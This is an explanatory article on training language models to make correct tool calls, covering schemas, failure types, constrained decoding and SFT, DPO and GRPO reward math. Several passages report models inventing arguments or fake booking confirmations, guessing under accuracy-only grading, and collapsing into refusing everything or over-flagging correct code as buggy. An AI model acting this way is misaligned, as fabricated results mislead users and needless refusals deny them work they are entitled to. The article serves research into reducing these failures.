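# Training language models to make correct tool calls and not invent them

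## Tool calls, the ways they fail, and the training methods used on them

A language model produces text, so it cannot look up a fare, move money or delete a file on its own. Developers connect it to tools, which are software functions that run when the model requests them in an agreed format. Each request is a tool call, structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool needs. The model works from a schema, which describes the tool's name, purpose, parameters and their types. The harness is the software that reads the model's calls, checks and executes them, and returns the results.

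Models sometimes call tools that do not exist or do not fit the task, or fill in values that nobody gave them. Researchers call these invented calls "tool hallucination". *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk above that of ordinary textual hallucination, because a false call can alter a database or move a robot arm as well as mislead a reader. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models not to make such calls, mostly with methods from alignment, the wider effort to make models behave as their users and developers intend.

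### One request from start to finish

Take a travel assistant with three tools, `search_flights`, `book_flight` and `get_weather`. The developer writes a schema for each. The one for booking might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Books a one-way flight and charges the stored card.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin": {"type": "string"},
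      "destination": {"type": "string"},
      "departure_date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["origin", "destination", "departure_date"]
  }
}
```

A user asks for a flight from Vienna to Lisbon and forgets to mention a date.

The application sends this message to the model together with the three schemas. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the company's servers insert the schemas into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes much the same arrangement for the Claude models. The schemas therefore reach the model as text in the prompt and take up room there like any other text.

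The model then continues the text. If it makes a call, it writes the call token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), with special markers around it. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, a post about tool-calling errors, describes the mechanism as "rather crude in-band signalling". Software on the receiving side looks for the markers and extracts what lies between them, which here could be:

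```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "arguments": {"origin": "Vienna", "destination": "Lisbon",
               "departure_date": "2026-11-14"}}
```

The harness looks up the name, checks the arguments, runs the booking function and sends the output back in a second request with an identifier that matches it to this call. The model reads the output and either makes another call or answers the user.

Every step worked, but the user now has a ticket for a date the model made up, when it could have asked. By default, both companies' interfaces let the model make no call, so it can defer by asking the user, looking for another tool, or saying that the task cannot be done. Some models defer more readily than others. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for ambiguous queries because it asks for clarification when needed, and warns that the smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". In documentation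 for an earlier generation, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet in particular might guess a location when a user asks about the weather without naming one.

### How a call fails

Xu and colleagues sort invented calls into four types: tool type, timing, format and content. The table illustrates each type with the flight booking and adds two related failures. An unnecessary call is a valid call to a real tool that the task did not require, and an invented result is a value or event that the model attributes to a tool although no tool returned it.

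| Failure | In the flight booking | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | The model calls `get_weather` to make the booking, or calls `reserve_seat`, which nobody defined | A program for the undefined name; a judgement of meaning for the unsuitable tool |
| Timing | The model has a list of flights, repeats `search_flights` with the same arguments and gets the same list | A program for the exact repeat; a judgement for a call that comes too early |
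| Format | The model omits `departure_date`, calls it `date`, or writes broken JSON | A program |
| Content | The model enters 14 November, which the user never said | A judgement of meaning |
| Unnecessary call | The user asks which country Lisbon is in, and the model runs `search_flights` to find out | A judgement of meaning |
| Invented result | No booking went through, and the model reports a confirmation code | A comparison of the reply with the harness's log |

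The categories overlap slightly. An exact repeat is both an unnecessary call and a timing error. Xu and colleagues count it as an invented call, and one of their scores includes a separate penalty for unnecessary calls of every kind. The tool-type category combines calling a tool that doesn't exist with calling one that doesn't suit the request. These errors have little in common for an engineer, because one line of code can check a name against a list, while judging whether a tool suits a request requires understanding both.

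Xu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, for that second kind of decision. Rules caught invalid JSON and missing parameters, while GPT-4o judged whether the tool suited the task, whether the call came at the right time, and whether each parameter value had a basis in what the user had written. Compared with human assessment, GPT-4o was right 92.7% of the time, and Xu and colleagues later used it to sort the responses from which they built training data. The test for parameter values seems too strict if taken literally, because a date that the model had properly fetched from the user's calendar would have no basis in the user's query.

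Some tool calls have the right structure but contain invalid values. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to it, uses flight booking as an example. A JSON schema can require that a date have the right format, but not that it be in the future. The booking tool's own code can check that. The proposal reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, typically sent dates in 2024 when users gave only a day and a month. It then repeated the same failing call three times because the client software intercepted the error message before it reached the model. The change puts such validation errors in the tool's result, where the model can read them and correct its call. Calls to unknown tools are still treated as protocol errors.

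Feedback of this kind helps when the user said "14 November" without a year, but much less when the user gave no date. The error message rules out past dates, so the model picks some day next month. The new call passes every check in the system, even though the model invented this date too.

### Constrained decoding, and what it cannot settle

A harness can also prevent the model from producing malformed calls. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a component called the sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding prevents the sampler from picking any token that would break a given grammar. If the grammar is built from the schemas, the output can contain only the permitted keys, with values of the permitted types. A grammar can also restrict the tool name to those of the available tools.

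In *OpenAI*, a short note from August 2024, the programmer Willison pointed out that open-source tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp could already constrain output this way for models with public weights, while OpenAI's function calling had not guaranteed valid JSON until then. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced the technique for OpenAI's own models that month. On OpenAI's tests of complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with the constraint scored 100%, and the older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. The gap overstates the constraint's effect, since the two models differ and OpenAI had also trained the newer one to understand complicated schemas.

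Ronacher made a cleaner comparison by holding the model fixed. He investigated why Claude Opus 4.8 kept adding keys that were not in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, to calls for the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. This happened in about 20% of continuations of one user's recorded session. In the invalid calls he inspected, the replacement text itself was correct. The failure disappeared in his runs when he turned on strict mode, the vendors' name for constrained decoding of tool calls. The evidence comes from one harness and the one transcript that reproduced the problem, but the explanation is mechanical and there is little reason to doubt it.

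None of this prevents the invented date. The grammar for `departure_date` accepts any string, or at best any string formatted as a date, so it accepts 14 November as well as the date the user had in mind. The correct value depends on what the user wants, and the grammar contains no information about that.

Strict mode can make this failure harder to detect. OpenAI requires developers who use it to mark every field as required. Without strict mode, a model might omit an unknown date, and the harness would report a missing parameter. With strict mode, a model that has started a `book_flight` call must write something in the date field. If it invents a date, the harness finds no missing parameter, and catching the error requires judging the call's meaning. Developers can avoid this by allowing null as a value, which helps if the model has learnt to use it. Settings that force a tool call have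 a similar effect. Anthropic implements them by writing the start of the model's reply in advance, so the model cannot ask a clarifying question first.

Whether to call, which of the real tools to use and what values to enter therefore depend mostly on what the model has learnt.

### Four training methods

In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, including the schemas and the conversation so far, and $y$ is a response, which may be a call, a question to the user or an answer. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns the response a probability of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

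**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The method needs somebody to supply good examples, and it contains no notion of a bad response. An example in which the assistant asks for the missing date makes asking more probable. It pushes the invented date down only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one.

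**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. The usual assumption about the choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The training then maximises

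$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own responses, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model differs from that reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the difference.

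**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a normalising factor. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is that best policy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The term cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model and its reference. Let $d_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the model gives a response more probability than the reference does and negative when it gives less. Then

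$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(d_\theta(x,y_w) - d_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. For the flight, $y_w$ could be a question about the date and $y_l$ the call with 14 November in it. Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the inner difference is zero and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as this difference grows. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in each update. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even while both responses become less probable.

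**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** returns to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network of about the same size as the language model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average over a group of attempts at the same prompt. The model produces $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including its tool calls), each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

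$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. Every token in a rollout shares its advantage, and the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right].$$

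$|y_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the current model divided by that token's probability under the model that generated the rollout. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much a large change in one update can raise the objective. The other symbols mean the same as before.

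Suppose that four rollouts answer the flight request. One asks for the date and earns 1, and the other three invent a date and earn 0. The advantages are then about 1.7 for asking and −0.6 for each invention. If all four invent a date, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the date from that group. DPO does not have this limitation in the same form, because a developer can write the preferred response by hand. GRPO needs a model that already asks for the date sometimes, and SFT beforehand is one way to get one. Large groups also help. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors.

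Later users have changed parts of the recipe. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, drops the divergence term and replaces the learned reward model used in *DeepSeekMath* with a rule-based verifier. A rule-based reward can penalise only the errors that a program can detect. A rule that checks only names and types gives full reward to the call with the invented date. To withhold the reward, the rule needs something to compare the date with, such as reference calls recorded as correct for the task.

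### From Toolformer to "reliability alignment"

The earliest of the well-known training schemes concentrated on whether a call was useful. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, scatter candidate calls through ordinary text, executed them all, and kept a call at position $i$ only if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f.$$

$L_i^+$ measures how badly the model predicts the following text when it has the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of the losses without any call and with the call but no result. A call was kept if its result reduced the loss by at least the threshold $\tau_f$, which works as an automatic filter against unnecessary calls. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the calculator examples from 3,680 to 138. SFT on the text with the remaining calls produced the final model. At inference, though, Schick and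 colleagues made calls more likely by letting the model start one whenever the opening marker was among its ten most probable next tokens. The model could call five tools, including a calculator and a calendar, and had learnt to use them from examples, without a schema.

A few months later, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often models invent tools in *Gorilla*. They collected 1,645 programming interfaces from three public libraries of machine-learning models and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write calls to them. They parsed each call into a syntax tree and searched their database for a match. They counted a call that matched nothing as a hallucination, "an entirely imagined tool", and a call to the wrong real interface as an error. This definition of hallucination is much narrower than that of Xu and colleagues, whose rates also include bad formats and made-up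 values, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

On Torch Hub interfaces, GPT-4 invented 36.55% of its calls and Gorilla 6.98%. GPT-4 had no documentation in that test, whereas Gorilla had been trained on calls from the same collection. Part of Gorilla's improvement was offset by more wrong calls to real interfaces, 33.87% compared with 24.7% for GPT-4, and the same happened on TensorFlow Hub. Gorilla was still considerably more accurate. Each of its training examples paired a request with an interface that could serve it, so Gorilla was not trained to decline requests.

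Xu and colleagues built their method, "reliability alignment", around that omission. They released a first version in December 2024 and published it at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. They argued that earlier training had taught models to choose among calls, all of which are bad choices when the user has left out the date. They added deferring as an option and ranked it below a correct call and above an invented one. They describe the result as the first framework of its kind for tools, and they take their notion of reliability, as much help as possible with as little hallucination as possible, from slightly earlier work on language models in general.

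## What the reward teaches an uncertain model, and how this relates to general alignment methods

Xu and colleagues' ranking of correct calls, deferring and invented calls is enough to guide the model when it can tell which kind of call it is about to make. Often it can't, and the differences in reward between the three outcomes also matter. Guessing a missing value makes sense if the penalty for an error is small, but not if it is large.

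Suppose that a correct call earns 1, deferring earns $d$, and an invented call costs $p$, so its reward is $-p$. Suppose also that the call the model would make is correct with probability $q$, and that every call is either correct or invented. Calling has an expected reward of $q-(1-q)p$, which exceeds $d$ exactly when

$$q > \frac{d+p}{1+p}.$$

If deferring earns no reward ($d=0$), the threshold without a penalty ($p=0$) is zero, so any chance of being right justifies a call. With $p=1$ the model should call only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $p=3$ only if it is right more than three times in four. If the user who forgot the date has one of the next 30 days in mind, all equally likely, a guess earns about 0.03 on average without a penalty, which is more than the zero for asking. With $p=1$ the guess earns about −0.93 on average. Raising the reward for deferring has a similar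 effect to raising the penalty. For example, $d=0.5$ with $p=1$ gives the same threshold as $d=0$ with $p=3$.

Statisticians know this result as Chow's reject rule, from 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. If an error costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the classifier should decline when its most probable class has probability at most $1-c$ (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio for three arbitrary costs, and substituting $-1$, $-d$ and $p$ produces the formula above. On Chow's scale, $d=0$ and $p=3$ mean that deferring costs a quarter as much as an error. The 2018 paper also notes that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

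### Accuracy-only scoring and the incentive to guess

With $d$ and $p$ both zero, the reward is plain accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring makes hallucination persist after training. When a grader awards only 0 or 1, and always 0 for "I don't know", declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine grade this way, and the other, WildBench, gives partial credit.

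Kalai and colleagues give an example that resembles the invented flight date. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text occur only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This part of the theory doesn't apply well to missing arguments, because the date the user has in mind isn't in any training text, and they exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt. Their argument about grading still applies, since it requires only that the model be uncertain. They note that search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because binary scoring still rewards guessing when a search is inconclusive.

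IBM Think reported a comparison from the same research on SimpleQA, a benchmark that lets models decline to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini declined much less often than a small model from the GPT-5 family, and it was wrong 75% of the time. It still seemed to beat the GPT-5 model on accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put it ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is the formula above with $d=0$, solved for $p$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (They list the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) If the instructions include the threshold, one model can be best at every threshold. Otherwise, each model makes some compromise between errors and missed answers, and no compromise suits every use. Tool-calling models usually aren't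 given a threshold. The schema for `book_flight` mentions that the tool charges a card, but not how sure the model should be before calling it.

The analysis so far describes an ideal test-taker that knows $q$ and acts on it, which language models do only partly. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they began to respond. They compared each model's scores for the most likely token that starts an answer and the most likely token that starts a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on all three benchmarks, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models). A small classifier that read the activity of a few percent of each model's components made the decision correctly 12.2 percentage points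 more often. The networks therefore contained information about answerability that their behaviour did not reflect, and training could teach them to use it. The study tested questions, not tool calls.

### What GRPO does with the penalty

GRPO compares rollouts on the same prompt, so it uses the share of correct calls in the group in place of $q$. The following results are derived from the advantage formula, assuming that each rollout receives exactly one of the three rewards and ignoring clipping and the divergence term.

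Suppose that a group of $G$ rollouts contains $k$ correct calls, $G-k$ invented ones and no deferring. The mean reward is $(k-(G-k)p)/G$ and the standard deviation is $(1+p)\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation gives

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{invented}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The penalty $p$ cancels out of the advantages. With three correct and five invented calls, the advantage is 1.29 for each correct call and −0.77 for each invented one, whether $p$ is 0, 1 or 100. If a model never defers in training, raising the penalty to make it more careful has no effect.

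A single deferring rollout brings the penalty back. Take eight rollouts, three correct, four invented and one deferring with a reward of 0:

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Advantage of a correct call | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Advantage of an invented call | −0.94 | −0.90 |
| Advantage of deferring | 0.13 | −0.18 |

With $p=1$ the update makes deferring more probable, and with $p=0.5$ less probable. The sign changes at $p=0.75$, where the rewards for three correct calls cancel the penalties for four invented ones. In general, deferring has a positive advantage when $d$ exceeds the average reward of the calls in the group, which happens when the fraction of correct calls is below $(d+p)/(1+p)$. Here the fraction is 3/7, or 0.43, which is between the thresholds of 0.33 for $p=0.5$ and 0.5 for $p=1$. So within a mixed group, GRPO applies Chow's rule with a noisy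 estimate of $q$.

The rule fails when a group contains no correct call. *TruthRL* (2025), which trains models to answer factual questions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, considers a group of one abstention and one hallucination. The abstention gets the higher advantage, as intended, whereas under accuracy-only scoring both would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. But because the group contains only two reward values, the payoffs cancel again, and abstaining has the same advantage for any abstention reward above the reward for an error. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining early in training. They can push it into what the paper calls an "abstention trap", where it declines everything before it has found out which questions it could answer.

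*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one remedy, a variant of GRPO called UCPO. It gives zero advantage to every response in a group unless the group contains both correct and incorrect ones. That seems sensible for a hard question, which has an answer the model might still find. It would work poorly for the booking without a date, where no call can be correct. Unless the developer labeled asking the user as the correct response, UCPO would discard every group from the prompts that should teach the model to ask.

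Groups in which almost every rollout defers distort the penalty in a different way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of a single answer among abstentions. In tool terms, one call among seven deferring rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, if it is correct and −2.65 if it is invented, however large the penalty. The average push is toward calling whenever $q$ exceeds one half, so the effective penalty is 1. A developer who sets $p=4.5$ wants a threshold of 0.82, but in these groups the model learns to call at anything above 0.5. Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty counts in full. With $p=3$, the lone call then has an advantage of 0.875 if it is correct and −2.625 if it is invented. Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the sign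 of an advantage within one group, but it changes how much each group counts relative to the others, which moves the threshold for training as a whole.

Che and colleagues also claim that the divergence term can fail to stop a model from learning to refuse everything. In their analysis, the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned number. Both the effect of the reward on $v$ and the pull back toward the reference model contain the factor $\sigma'(v)$, which approaches zero as answering becomes rare. The model can therefore drift into refusing everything while its average reward rises toward zero, which makes the training curve look like steady improvement. This can happen only if answering everything loses reward on average, meaning that average $q$ is below the threshold, and if prompts share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so that training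 on hard prompts also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.

The proofs cover simplified models rather than full transformers. But Che and colleagues also produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. They recommend having the model always answer and report its confidence, training that report with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, and applying the threshold only at deployment. This could be useful for tool calls because a harness could require more confidence for `book_flight` than for `get_weather`, though their experiments did not involve tools.

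$q$ also changes as the model trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that give a guaranteed amount $b$ for one response and a larger amount $r$ for an attempt that passes a check. In one setting, the model gets the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know" to grade-school math problems, so $b$ corresponds to $d$, and there is no penalty for errors. Attempting has the higher expected reward when $qr>b$. They tested this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and bug-finding in code, with $q$ measured before training. No run that started with $qr/b$ above 1 ended with the model taking the guaranteed reward almost everywhere.

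When the ratio was slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, Bottman and Oblomkov trained four runs with a real checker and four with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random with the same initial probability. In all the checked runs, the attempt rate fell at first and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the remaining attempts became better and the real $q$ rose past the threshold. All the lottery runs collapsed. On the harder puzzles, they got better results by rewarding attempts generously at first and cutting that reward later. If this transfers to tool calls, it may be better to start with a modest reward for deferring and raise it once the model's calls have improved, because a model that learns early to ask about everything makes few calls and so gets little practice.

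Too much reward in either direction can teach a model to use the rewarded behavior where it is wrong. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for correct bug reports at three times the break-even rate, two code models labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy. Similarly, a tool-calling model rewarded too much for asking about missing dates could learn to ask about dates the user has already given.

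### What DPO and SFT do with it

DPO has no term for $p$. Its training data record which response is better, but not by how much. The loss determines how the method behaves under uncertainty.

Consider a set of contexts that the model cannot tell apart. Each comes with one pair, a call and a deferring response, and the labels prefer the call in a share $q$ of them. Let $h$ be the change that training has made to the log-odds of calling relative to the reference model. The average loss is

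$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta h)=q$. Solving for the odds gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{call})}{\pi_\theta(\text{defer})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{call})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{defer})}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The derivation assumes plenty of data, a model that can set the two probabilities freely, and training that reaches the minimum, though real training often doesn't. It also assumes that the model has only these two responses to choose from.

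With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of calling rise by a factor of 58 when $q=0.6$ and fall by the same factor when $q=0.4$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a slight majority in the labels into near-certainty, and the direction of the change always flips at $q=0.5$. With a larger $\beta$, the reference model matters more. A reference model that calls nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1. At $q=0.4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum lowers them only to 4 to 1, so the model still calls 80% of the time in contexts where the labels mostly favour deferring.

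If the labels come from checking whether each call was correct, a wrong weather lookup and a wrong booking have the same effect on training. A developer can fix this by counting each pair that prefers deferring $w$ times, which moves the turning point from one half to $w/(1+w)$, so $w$ plays the same role as $p$ in the reward. Labels can also reflect the stakes directly. Annotators who think about the stored card may prefer that the model ask a question, even when the booking is 80% likely to be right. In that case, $q$ in the DPO formula is how often annotators prefer the call, not the chance that the call is correct.

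With explicit payoffs, the optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference odds by $\exp\big((q(1+p)-p-d)/\beta\big)$. The exponent changes sign exactly at Chow's threshold. DPO replaces the expected gain, $q(1+p)-p-d$, with $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, the reward gap that fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry model.

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its training data. If 60% of the examples in indistinguishable contexts contain a tool call, the loss is lowest when the model gives a call a probability of 60%. Sampling from those probabilities then produces a call 60% of the time, while always choosing the more likely option produces one every time.

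### Abstention rewards in question answering

Outside tool use, researchers have tried many of these payoffs on models that may answer "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the threshold directly in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, which has four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for declining. For each value of that reward, the table lists the threshold it implies and the percentages of questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

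| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The pattern fits the theory well. At −0.5, a blind guess among four options reaches the threshold, and neither model declined any questions. Granite answered 46.8% correctly before training, when it had no option to decline. Its behavior changed abruptly between thresholds of 0.375 and 0.5, where answering every question began to earn less reward than declining. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest threshold, and did not collapse. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from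 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

Training with a reward of 0.3 made Qwen more cautious. It gave 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the untrained model that could decline, but also about 17 points fewer right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to decline at all. The untrained model declined only 0.03% of the time, so a group of eight rollouts would contain an "I don't know" about once in 400 prompts, and GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then began with SFT on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model was wrong on 26% of problems, compared with 54% for the untrained one, and they count that as a success. But the model trained with reinforcement learning alone was wrong on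 34% and correct on 66%. Adding SFT lowered wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31, to 35%, so teaching a model to decline at random is probably not a good start.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at one half for every question. It replaces the zero reward for abstaining with one that depends on how often the model's own attempts at the question succeed: 1 if all fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. This strengthens the learning signal for very easy and very hard questions. But it does not seem to move the threshold, because the expected reward for an attempt at those same three success rates is −1, 0 and 1, so attempting and abstaining still earn the same reward at one half.

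In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) studied questions that nobody could answer because a condition is missing or contradictory, a problem closer to missing tool arguments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on 4,600 examples, then with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On these, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second language model judged that the response correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting earned an additional reward on both kinds of question.

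After training, the model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly identified the missing information in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, refused 52.2%. The trained model also refused slightly more answerable questions (20.4%, up from 18.8%), but its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. On two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues had not used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by about ten percentage points.

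One of Liang and colleagues' controls suggests that these gains reduced accuracy on answerable questions, contrary to their conclusion. When they left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable ones with only 0.5% false refusals, but it refused just 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. Learning to refuse therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points. Simple prompting was also a strong alternative to training. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusals to 59.2%.

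The penalty for needless refusals raises how sure the model should be that a question is unanswerable before it refuses. Suppose the model would get half of the answerable questions right and could always explain what is missing from the unanswerable ones. With a penalty of 1, it should refuse when it considers a question more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. Without a penalty, that threshold drops to 33%. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, false refusals rose to 36.2% and refusals of unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%. A penalty of 0.5 gave results close to those for a penalty of 1.

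This reward teaches the model to notice when a request is missing information, which is what matters for a tool call with an unspecified date. But a developer who copies the scheme should know that it also teaches the model to bluff when it lacks knowledge. If the model is sure that a question has an answer but does not know it, a guess earns at least 0, while an honest "I don't know" earns −1.

### What tool training shares with RLHF and honesty training

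Training a model to make tool calls can use the same algorithms as general alignment. SFT, DPO and GRPO need only text responses and some way to compare or score them, so the mathematics is the same whether the text is a poem or a tool call. Xu and colleagues could therefore include an RLHF baseline in their experiments without inventing a new method. Tool-call training differs from general alignment in where the labels come from and what the model may do.

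RLHF for helpfulness trains on people's choices between responses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that both RLHF and DPO pass this preference on to the model. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite evidence that the same methods reduce hallucinations such as common misconceptions. The two claims are compatible because an annotator can recognise a popular myth more easily than an obscure falsehood. If a user requests a flight without giving a date, a confirmation for 14 November looks helpful to anyone who does not reread the request and notice the omission.

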